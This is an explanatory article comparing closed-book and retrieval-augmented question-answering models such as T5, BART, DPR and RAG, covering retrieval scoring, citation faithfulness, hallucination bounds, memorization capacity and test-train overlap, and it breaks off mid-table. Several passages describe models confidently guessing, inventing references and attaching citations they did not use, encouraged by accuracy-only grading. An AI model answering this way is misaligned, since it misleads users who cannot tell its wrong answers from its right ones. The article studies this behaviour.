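# Can question-answering models that show no evidence be trusted, and what does retrieved evidence add?

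## How closed-book and retrieval-based systems answer a question

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary words and returns an answer, often a name, a date or a short phrase. In the open-domain version of the task, the question can be about anything, and the system isn't given a document that contains the answer. Researchers have built two kinds of system for this version. A closed-book system receives only the question and answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A retrieval-based system fetches text from a collection or the web and uses it as input along with the question.

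The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" come from exams. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared a system that can search to a student with the book open on the desk, and their own model to a student who had to memorize everything beforehand. Their example was a question about when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born. Both systems can answer it, the first by looking up the date and the second by recalling it from training.

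### Answering from the parameters

Roberts and colleagues used Google's T5, a text-to-text model, which takes text as input and generates text as output. Many language models of the time, such as Google's BERT, could only label or pick out words in their input. A closed-book system has no passage to pick an answer from, so it needs a model that can generate the answer.

T5 acquired its knowledge by filling in blanks. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) assembled about 750 gigabytes of English text from an April 2019 crawl of the web. They filtered out a good deal of unwanted text, including every page with a curly bracket, since curly brackets usually mean computer code. Their procedure removes 15% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) from each stretch of text, puts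 a marker in each gap, and trains the model to output the missing pieces. For example, if "for inviting" and "last" are removed from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", T5 has to supply them.

Training checks how much probability the model gave to the true missing tokens, and adjusts the parameters to raise it. For an input $x$ and target tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, the quantity that training drives down is

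$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the formula mentions facts. Some blanks, though, are much easier to fill for a model that has the facts. Roberts and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, from which the procedure has removed most of the name. A model that gets good at restoring such sentences has in some form linked the name to the date. Whether it has linked this particular name to this particular date is another matter, and the formula guarantees nothing about it.

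Facebook AI's BART is trained in a similar way. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (*BART*, 2019) masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled its sentences, and trained the model to reproduce the original document. A single mask replaces each missing span, whatever its length, so the model must also predict how many tokens are missing. The training text was 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages.

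Pre-training of this sort produces a model that repairs text. Researchers then fine-tune it to answer questions by training it again, much more briefly, on question-answer pairs. Roberts and colleagues gave T5 each question with a short prefix naming the task, and trained it to output the literal text of the answer. They did not use the matching documents that came with their datasets. They ran 20,000 training steps, but accuracy on held-out questions typically levelled off after a few hundred. Such a quick plateau fits better with the idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to answer in the right form, using what it has already stored, than with the idea that the model learns its facts at this stage.

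Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, fine-tuned BART to answer questions like "Where was Dante born?" and pointed out that popular test sets share many questions and answers with their training sets. When BART gets one of these shared questions right, the answer may come from its pre-training or from a cue in the fine-tuning pairs, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

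To answer the Roosevelt question, the fine-tuned T5 computes a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, outputs the most likely one, adds it to what it has written so far, and repeats until it reaches an end marker. If the model recalls the date correctly, the answer is "1882". If the link between name and date is weak or missing, the same procedure produces some other year that looks just as plausible. Researchers call what a model can recall this way its parametric memory.

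Token probabilities provide a rough measure of a model's confidence. How useful that measure is depends on calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. For a closed-book answer with no supporting evidence, a well-calibrated confidence is about the most a user could hope for.

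### Answering from fetched text

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, whose two-part design later systems followed. A retriever picked five articles from the more than five million in Wikipedia, and a reader searched the paragraphs of those articles for the stretch of text most likely to be the answer.

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval-based system needs an index, a structure that lets it find relevant text without reading the whole collection. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. The retriever scores these passages against the question and returns the top $k$, where $k$ is usually between 20 and 100.

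The traditional way to score them is by keyword. A formula with the name BM25, which grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s, gives a passage $D$ the following score for a question $Q$:

$$\sum_{w \in Q} \text{IDF}(w) \cdot \frac{f(w,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,D)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the passage, and $\text{IDF}(w)$ is a weight that is larger for words that are rarer in the collection. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word but levels off, so fifty repetitions of "Roosevelt" add little more to the score than a few would. The ratio $|D|/\text{avg}$ compares the passage's length with the average and is used to offset the advantage that long passages get from containing more words. $k_1$ and $b$ are settings. In the Roosevelt question, "when" and "was" add almost nothing to the score because they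 occur in nearly every passage, while "Roosevelt" adds a lot and "Franklin" helps rank passages about him above those about Theodore.

Keyword scoring breaks down when question and passage use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has "villain". Their own retriever compares meanings, or something close to meanings. One copy of BERT turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers, a second copy does the same for every passage in advance, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors:

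$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

Training raises this score for a question and a relevant passage $p^+$ and lowers it for irrelevant passages $p^-_j$, by minimizing

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the top 20 passages found by Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever included one with the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. SQuAD's question writers had the paragraph in front of them, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that they reused its words, which would favor BM25 because it matches keywords.

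A passage can meet the "contained the answer" standard without supporting the answer. For example, it can contain "1882" and "Roosevelt" without giving a birth date. The retriever's training has the same weakness. Three of the datasets supplied no usable passages, so for those the researchers treated the highest-ranking BM25 passage that contained the answer as relevant. A retriever trained this way is good at finding text where the answer occurs. Such text is usually also evidence for the answer, but the procedure doesn't check whether it is.

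In this system, the reader then gives each retrieved passage a selection score, estimates for every position the probability that the answer starts or ends there, and copies out the best stretch of text from the passage with the highest selection score. Because a reader of this kind copies its answer from a passage, anyone can go to that passage and see the words "January 1882" where the reader found them.

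### BART with an index

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, replaced the reader that copies answers with one that writes them. They joined Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever to the 400-million-parameter version of BART and called the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. BART can therefore be used in both kinds of system. It is a closed-book model when fine-tuned on questions alone, and the reader of a retrieval-based system when passages from an index are added to its input.

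The joining itself is simple. The system fetches a handful of passages (5 or 10 in training), attaches each one separately to the question, and has BART work out how probable each candidate answer is with that passage in view. Then it averages over the passages, giving more weight to those that the retriever scored higher:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

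Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $z$ is a passage; $\eta$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the retriever and of BART. Suppose the retriever finds two passages and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and BART gives "1882" a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The total probability of "1882" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A variant of the system computes this weighted average separately for each token, so different passages can contribute different words. Training rewards only correct answers, with no labels for which passage is right. It adjusts BART and the question encoder but not the index.

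An answer from this system can no longer be traced to a single passage, because several passages may have contributed to it and BART can also draw on its parametric memory. On Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A reader that can only copy from the passages would score zero on these questions. Some of the system's correct answers may have come from hints in the passages, and some surely came from memory.

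In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues showed the system using its memory as it wrote quiz clues about Hemingway. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first token of the title, and then its influence faded. BART could complete the title from "The Sun" without any passages, so the retrieved text had only helped the system start the title.

### Supporting facts and hops

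A retrieved passage is any passage the search returned. A supporting fact is a sentence or passage that the system offers as evidence for its answer. For the *HotpotQA* dataset, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to write about 113,000 questions and mark the sentences needed to answer each one. A system can output its own choice of sentences, and researchers can compare that choice with the workers'.

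The Roosevelt question needs one supporting fact. Yang and colleagues wanted harder questions, such as when the singer of Radiohead was born. Answering that requires finding out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then looking up his birthday. Each step from one fact to another is a hop, and a question that requires combining two or more facts, often from different documents, is a multi-hop question. Some multi-hop questions are comparisons, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. A single search with the question as the query scores each passage separately and can miss the fact needed for a later hop. *If You Want to Go Far Go Together* (Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu, 2021) shows this with a biology question that shares few words with its linking sentence.

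### What each design costs

A closed-book system is simpler to run because there is no index to build. Roberts and colleagues note that skipping the search and the reading of long documents also saves a large amount of computation and memory. But their best results needed about 11 billion parameters, which they admit can be prohibitively expensive. BART with an index scored higher on Natural Questions with a small fraction of that many parameters.

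The index takes time to build. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to turn their passages into vectors and another 8.5 hours on a server to index them, compared with about half an hour for a keyword index. Search can also fail. With the better retriever, the top 20 passages still lacked the answer for about a fifth of the questions in Natural Questions. Earlier work they cite found that the share of exactly right answers on SQuAD fell from above 80% to below 40% when the system had to find the paragraph itself.

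Retrieval-based systems draw on text that people can read and replace. Lewis and colleagues tested replacement by asking the same system who held 82 political offices, all of which had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, once with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and once with one from 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the old index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the new one. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The system was not retrained, so BART's memory stayed the same throughout, which is decent evidence that the answers to questions like these followed the text. An error in the index will therefore reach the answers just as easily as a correction.

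T5's own researchers, Roberts and colleagues, wrote that open-book models typically give some indication of what information they used, while T5 "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way" and makes up realistic-looking answers when it is unsure. They added that they could not ensure that the model learned a given fact, and had no way to explicitly update or remove one afterwards. Yadav and colleagues similarly note that many systems that work without evidence texts leave the user with no explanation of the answer, while a system with retrieval can show the texts it found.

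Calling those texts an explanation is generous, as the Hemingway experiment suggests. Three separate questions are in play when someone decides whether to trust an answer:

- Is the answer right, so that Roosevelt really was born in 1882?
- Does the cited text state or imply the claim? This is citation support.
- Did the cited text, besides supporting the claim, help to cause the model to make it? This is citation faithfulness.

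An answer with a citation can be correct without being supported by the citation, or supported without being correct. The citation may also be unfaithful, meaning that the system didn't use the source to produce the answer. If a system copies a wrong date from a careless web page, the citation supports the answer and may well be faithful, but the answer is wrong. If it recalls the correct date, 1882, from training and then attaches a good encyclopedia entry, the answer is right and the citation supports it, but the citation is unfaithful. A closed-book answer has no citation to assess, so the only question is whether it is right, and the user has no evidence to check it against.

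### Assistants in 2026

The assistants that people use in 2026 can work either way, so the same assistant can show evidence for one answer and none for the next. Often the model itself determines whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when it can draw on established facts. Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* describes a switch for turning search off, and users can also tell Claude whether to search. ChatGPT may search automatically or at the user's request, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Web search* describes an optional search tool that returns answers with citations, for programmers who build on the company's models.

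Anthropic's developer guide includes an example similar to the Roosevelt question. In the sample response, Claude searches for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and answers that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The sample lists 6,039 input tokens for this one-line answer, most of them presumably search results, and Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches in addition to the charge for tokens. The citation links to Wikipedia and quotes up to 150 characters from the opening of the article. The quotation includes the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader has to open the page to check the town. A model of this generation could very likely have given the date without searching, and the response doesn't show whether the date came from the page or from the model's training.

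## What theory says about answers given from memory

Researchers can prove limits on how often a model's parametric memory will produce a wrong date, given some assumptions about the training text and the model. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the best-known limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They showed that certain models must hallucinate, meaning produce plausible falsehoods, about certain facts at a rate that depends on how often such facts occur in the training text.

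### Facts that occur once

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Examples are a stranger's birthday and what she had for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts follow from a rule. For example, a model that has learned how to compare numbers can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen that pair. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts.

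Suppose a training text mentions people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. In 1953, I. J. Good published Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability that the next item sampled will be new. This probability is close to the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. So about 20% of further birthday mentions from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays the training text doesn't contain.

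A base model, which has had only pre-training, imitates its training text. It will therefore state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the sources do, 20% of the time, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The birthdays that occur once in the training text serve as a measure of how many the model never saw, but they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

In symbols, Kalai and Vempala proved that with a probability of at least 99%,

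$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the share of the model's statements that are hallucinations, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that occur once in training. $\text{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from those of the text it imitates. $|F|$ is the number of facts, $|H|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods, and $n$ is the number of training documents. There are so many possible falsehoods about lunches that the third term on the right is almost zero.

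For birthdays it doesn't. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so that term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature*, proved a version that works for birthdays. It also allows for questions, and for "I don't know" as a valid response. Again with a probability of at least 99%,

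$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the error rate, $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question occurs only once, $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, and $\delta$ is a weaker measure of miscalibration. With 20% of the examples occurring once, 364 wrong answers, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is

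$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18$$

The model must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that gets at most 20.1% wrong in this example, so the guaranteed minimum can't be much higher. That minimum drops below 8% if the training text has a million examples instead of 100 million.

Both theorems assume that the training text contains no errors, and the later version also assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Errors in the text would raise the error rate. Other departures from the assumptions could lower it, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, since some facts are partly systematic. For example, a model that has learned that Roosevelt became president in 1933 can rule out most years for his birth without having seen the date.

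In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that occurred once in the training text. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of that text, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved hallucination. Both results fit the bound, but such simulations make simplifying assumptions close to those of the theory.

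### How a model can escape the bound

In these theorems, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a certain probability appear in natural text about that often, on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also uses the more familiar sense of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

A model can be calibrated in both senses and still hallucinate. If it is asked for a birthday that was not in its training data, it may give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 and then output one of them. The date is almost certainly wrong, even though the model's confidence in it is exactly right. A reader who saw that probability would ignore the date, but most readers are not shown it.

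A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. If it gives the right birthday for everyone in its training text and outputs "I don't know" for everyone else, it makes no errors. The theorem still holds because the model is badly calibrated, in the sense that it doesn't imitate its sources. The sources state birthdays for the unfamiliar 20% and the model never does, so $\delta$ is about 0.20 and cancels the singleton rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, built from a question-answer database and a calculator, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects that reading, because models can abstain when uncertain.

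Giving up calibration doesn't prevent hallucination if the model keeps answering. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions and proved that a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone can't remove the problem as long as the model gives probability to such statements.

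If a closed-book system always answers, it will get about 364 in 365 birthdays wrong for people it has never encountered, no matter how well calibrated it is. T5 is close to this case because Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned it to output an answer to each question.

### Why guessing pays

The further training that turns a base model into an assistant could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 preprint that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

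A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let $c$ be the model's confidence, the probability that its answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. Abstaining scores 0, and answering has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,L$$

Suppose the examiner wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold $t$. Setting the penalty at $L = t/(1-t)$ achieves this. Answering then pays when

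$$c > (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $c - ct > t - ct$, which is just $c > t$.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident should abstain, which scores 0, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. On a test with no penalty, the same model with the same knowledge should guess, because its expected score is 0.6. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it, as students do in exams with negative marking.

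Abstaining also reduces the number of right answers. In a case study for the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 short factual questions twice each and abstain when it judged the two answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, and right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A ranking by accuracy would put the more cautious system lower.

Kalai and colleagues rightly call the proof that guessing is optimal trivial. Their more substantial claim is that developers have made their models guess by pursuing accuracy scores. The evidence for this is indirect. The case study shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a method that removes two-thirds of the errors, but it doesn't show how any developer actually chose. Still, the incentive to guess is real, and it remains when search is added, because a retrieval-based system whose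 search finds nothing also gets a better accuracy score by guessing.

### How many facts fit in the parameters

Rare facts can't account for all hallucinations. References to published papers usually appear many times on the web, in reference lists, indexes and researchers' own pages, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model's parameters have to encode a great deal besides the titles of papers.

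Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage capacity of language models using biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, trained models on the biographies, and calculated how many bits of information a model must hold to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The birth dates had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so one date takes $\log_2 67{,}200$, or about 16 bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored 1 bit per parameter.

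Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorized. As they added more strings, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the model and the training.

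The largest T5 has about 11 billion parameters. Multiplying by the bits per parameter, and dividing by eight to get bytes, gives these totals:

| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Total bits for 11 billion parameters | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies, 1,000 meetings with each fact | 2 | 22 billion | 2.75 GB |
| Invented biographies, 100 meetings with each fact | 1 | 11 billion | 1.4 GB |
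| Random strings, 2025 | 3.6 | 39.6 billion | 5 GB |
| Random strings, 2026 | 0.78 | 8.6 billion | 1.1 GB |

At 16 bits each, 22 billion bits would hold nearly 1.4 billion birth dates if the model stored nothing else and the names took up no space. This is a long extrapolation, because none of these experiments used T5, and the models in which Morris and colleagues measured capacity had at most 20 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as T5.

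Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together hold less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model the size of T5 could store that much at 2 bits per parameter, but might not be able to at 1 bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. The two collections differ, but such a large gap suggests that nobody yet has a reliable figure for the amount of real-world knowledge.

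The quality of the training text also affects how many facts a model can store. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with each useful token, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker before the useful text, like a website's name at the top of each page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. T5 learned from a filtered crawl of the web, so some loss of this kind seems likely. Later training can also damage what a model has stored, as tests on BART have found.

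A model's theoretical capacity therefore guarantees little about any particular fact. How often the fact appears in the training text seems a better guide, since the singleton bound doesn't apply to common facts and models store them more efficiently. Roosevelt's birth date is on thousands of pages, while a town clerk's may be in one obituary. An index, by contrast, keeps the obituary as faithfully as the encyclopedia. Kalai and Vempala see this as a reason to let models consult a database of facts, even one built only from the training text. But a stored fact helps only if the search finds it, and vector search has its own theoretical limit.

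### Trust without evidence

These results concern rates, so they don't show that any particular answer is wrong. A closed-book model may well have the town clerk's birthday right. The model's record on similar questions can give a reader a reason to believe its answer without seeing evidence. People trust thermometers on the same basis, usually without knowing how they work. But someone who has the right answers must first score the model on many questions like the reader's.

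The second requirement is harder to meet. A model that got 1% of common facts and 41% of obscure ones wrong would have an overall error rate of 5% on a test where nine out of ten questions were about common facts. For a question about an obscure fact, such as the name of the town clerk, that figure would understate the error rate by a factor of about eight. The theory gives reason to expect such gaps because Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to each type of fact separately. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that counts from the training data could be used to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate. However, an ordinary reader has no way to make those counts.

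Confidence scores can help readers judge which answers to trust if the scores vary with the question. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a weather forecaster who always predicts the yearly average chance of rain. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

Suppose two calibrated models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. One reports 80% confidence every time. The other reports 95% on 800 questions, of which 760 are right, and 20% on the remaining 200, of which 40 are right. A reader who checks only the second model's 200 doubtful answers will catch 160 of its 200 errors. The first model's confidence scores don't help the reader choose which answers to check.

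It is doubtful how useful the confidence of today's assistants is. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the base model was well calibrated and later training made it less so. Readers could also tell a model how sure it must be before it answers. In the *Nature* case study, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer in one run and 90% in another. All four would have scored higher in both runs by never answering, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right in the first run and fewer than 90% in the second.

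Even excellent calibration doesn't show which answers are wrong. Of the 800 answers that the second model gave with 95% confidence, 40 are wrong, and they look like the other 760. This may not matter to a librarian who is filling in thousands of birth years and can accept 5% errors, because the quality of the catalogue depends on the average. It matters to someone who needs a single date for a legal document. The date is probably right, but that person needs information about this particular answer to find out whether it is one of the 40.

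Asking a model the same question again provides a little evidence of whether its answer is right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season. Anyone who asked more than once would have stopped believing it. But a model can also repeat a mistake. In the Gemini case study, 9% of the questions still got a wrong answer after the consistency check.

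## Tests of what T5 and BART remember

In 2020, Roberts and colleagues tested how many questions T5 could answer from its parametric memory. They used Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA, three datasets on which researchers had been testing retrieval-based systems. The questions in WebQuestions come from web searches, and their answers are entries in Freebase, a database of facts. TriviaQA contains questions from quiz league websites.

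The usual score on these datasets is exact match. A program lowercases the model's answer and the reference answers, removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces, and counts the model's answer as right only if it is identical to one of the references.

### Size and salient span masking

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 in four sizes, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, and larger models did better on every dataset. The score rose from 23.8 to 42.3 on TriviaQA, but only from 25.9 to 32.6 on Natural Questions, or about four points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, T5 would have needed around 2,000 billion parameters to match the 41.5 that Karpukhin and colleagues reached on Natural Questions with dense passage retrieval. This estimate extrapolates from only four models, but increasing size alone was clearly an inefficient way to add right answers.

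Changing which words are blanked out in pre-training took much less computation. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency ___ the UK". Filling the first gap takes knowledge of the world, while anyone who knows English can put "of" in the second. T5's ordinary pre-training removes words at random, so much of the training is on gaps like the second. Guu and colleagues' method, salient span masking, removes only names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969". A version of BERT trained to recognize names finds them, and a simple pattern search finds the dates.

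The method of masking names and dates was developed for a retrieval-based system that learns to search during pre-training. On the Natural Questions development set, the system scored 38.2 with names and dates masked, 35.3 with random stretches of text masked, and 32.3 with random tokens masked.

Roberts and colleagues pre-trained T5 for another 100,000 steps with this method, on Wikipedia sentences that Guu and colleagues had collected. The largest T5's score rose from 32.6 to 34.8 on Natural Questions, from 37.2 to 40.8 on WebQuestions and from 42.3 to 51.0 on TriviaQA.

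The extra Wikipedia text might have caused this gain, so the researchers also trained T5 on the same sentences with ordinary random masking, which brought no significant improvement. More training on whole Wikipedia articles made almost no difference either, perhaps because the web crawl used to train T5 already contained many of them. The gain therefore came from the choice of masked words. A closed-book model can evidently be trained on a fact many times and still be unable to produce it in an answer, if the training seldom required it to supply that fact.

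### Scores beside retrieval-based systems

The table gives exact-match scores for T5, dense passage retrieval, and a system combining BART with an index, which Lewis and colleagues built in the same year. Both retrieval-based systems had several variants, and the table gives the score of whichever did best on each dataset.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, public set | TriviaQA, official test |
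|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 43.4 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| T5, 11 billion, salient span masking | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| Dense passage retrieval | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 | – |
| BART with an index | 44.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 68.0 |

TriviaQA has two columns because researchers used two different sets of test questions, and the official one is easier. BART with an index and T5 each score about ten points higher on it. T5's 60.5 is from the official set and dense passage retrieval's 57.9 is from the other, so the two scores can't be compared directly. On the same questions, T5 was about seven points behind dense passage retrieval.

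Retrieval-based systems led on all three datasets with far fewer parameters. BART with an index has 626 million, about a seventeenth as many as the largest T5. But the lead depended on good search. When Karpukhin and colleagues used keyword search with their own reader, the system scored 32.6 on Natural Questions, the same as the largest T5 without salient span masking. On WebQuestions, T5 was close to dense passage retrieval, and a T5 variant pre-trained only on unlabeled text scored 42.8, slightly ahead of it. In 2020, it was reasonable to think a closed-book model might catch up.

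### The answers that exact match counted as wrong

T5 writes its answers freely, so a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference answer. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the scoring program had marked wrong, and found that 93 of them (62%) were in fact wrong. For example, when asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, T5 answered "confetti", but the reference answer is "warmth".

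Flaws in the test caused the other 57 errors. In 20 cases T5 worded a correct answer differently from the reference answer, for example by giving the actress Kate Mulgrew's full name. In another 20 the list of reference answers was incomplete. For a question about where the US launches space shuttles from, the list had only "Florida", so T5's answer, a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, counted as wrong. The remaining 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. For instance, who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland depends on the date.

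After dropping the unanswerable questions and giving credit for right answers that had been marked wrong, Roberts and colleagues estimated T5's real score at 57.8. This score can't be compared with dense passage retrieval's 41.5, because nobody had rechecked that system's errors in the same way. Roberts and colleagues thought retrieval-based systems would also gain from such a check, though less.

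Even by the corrected count, T5 was wrong on 42% of the questions, and nothing distinguished a wrong answer, such as "confetti", from a right one. Looking inside the model doesn't help a user much. In *A Peek Into the Memory of T5*, Alkhaldi, Chu and Kurohashi (2022) disabled parts of T5 to see how its answers changed. T5 has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Disabling parts of the encoder tended to produce a different answer, such as "Panama" instead of "Southern Egypt", while disabling parts of the decoder more often garbled the original answer, so that the actor Jason Flemyng became "Jason Fle".

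Alkhaldi and colleagues concluded that the encoder finds the person or thing that is the answer, and the decoder spells out the name. This is an advance on Roberts and colleagues' remark that T5 stores its knowledge in an inexplicable way. But knowing how T5 arrives at "Panama" doesn't help a user tell whether "Panama" is right.

### Questions repeated from training

The datasets had a more serious problem. Their makers had split each collection of questions at random into training and test sets. This left no exact duplicates, but nobody had checked whether test questions were paraphrases of training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each one, they showed annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers and asked whether any was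 a paraphrase.

About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA had a paraphrase in the training set, as did 27.5% of those in WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" was paired with the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". The answers to 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions, 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions also appeared in the training set.

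Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel then scored several systems separately on test questions with a paraphrase in training, on new questions whose answer had occurred in training, and on new questions with new answers. Their list included Fusion-in-Decoder, a retrieval-based system in which the 770-million-parameter T5 reads 100 passages at once. They also built a deliberately simple system that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

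| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
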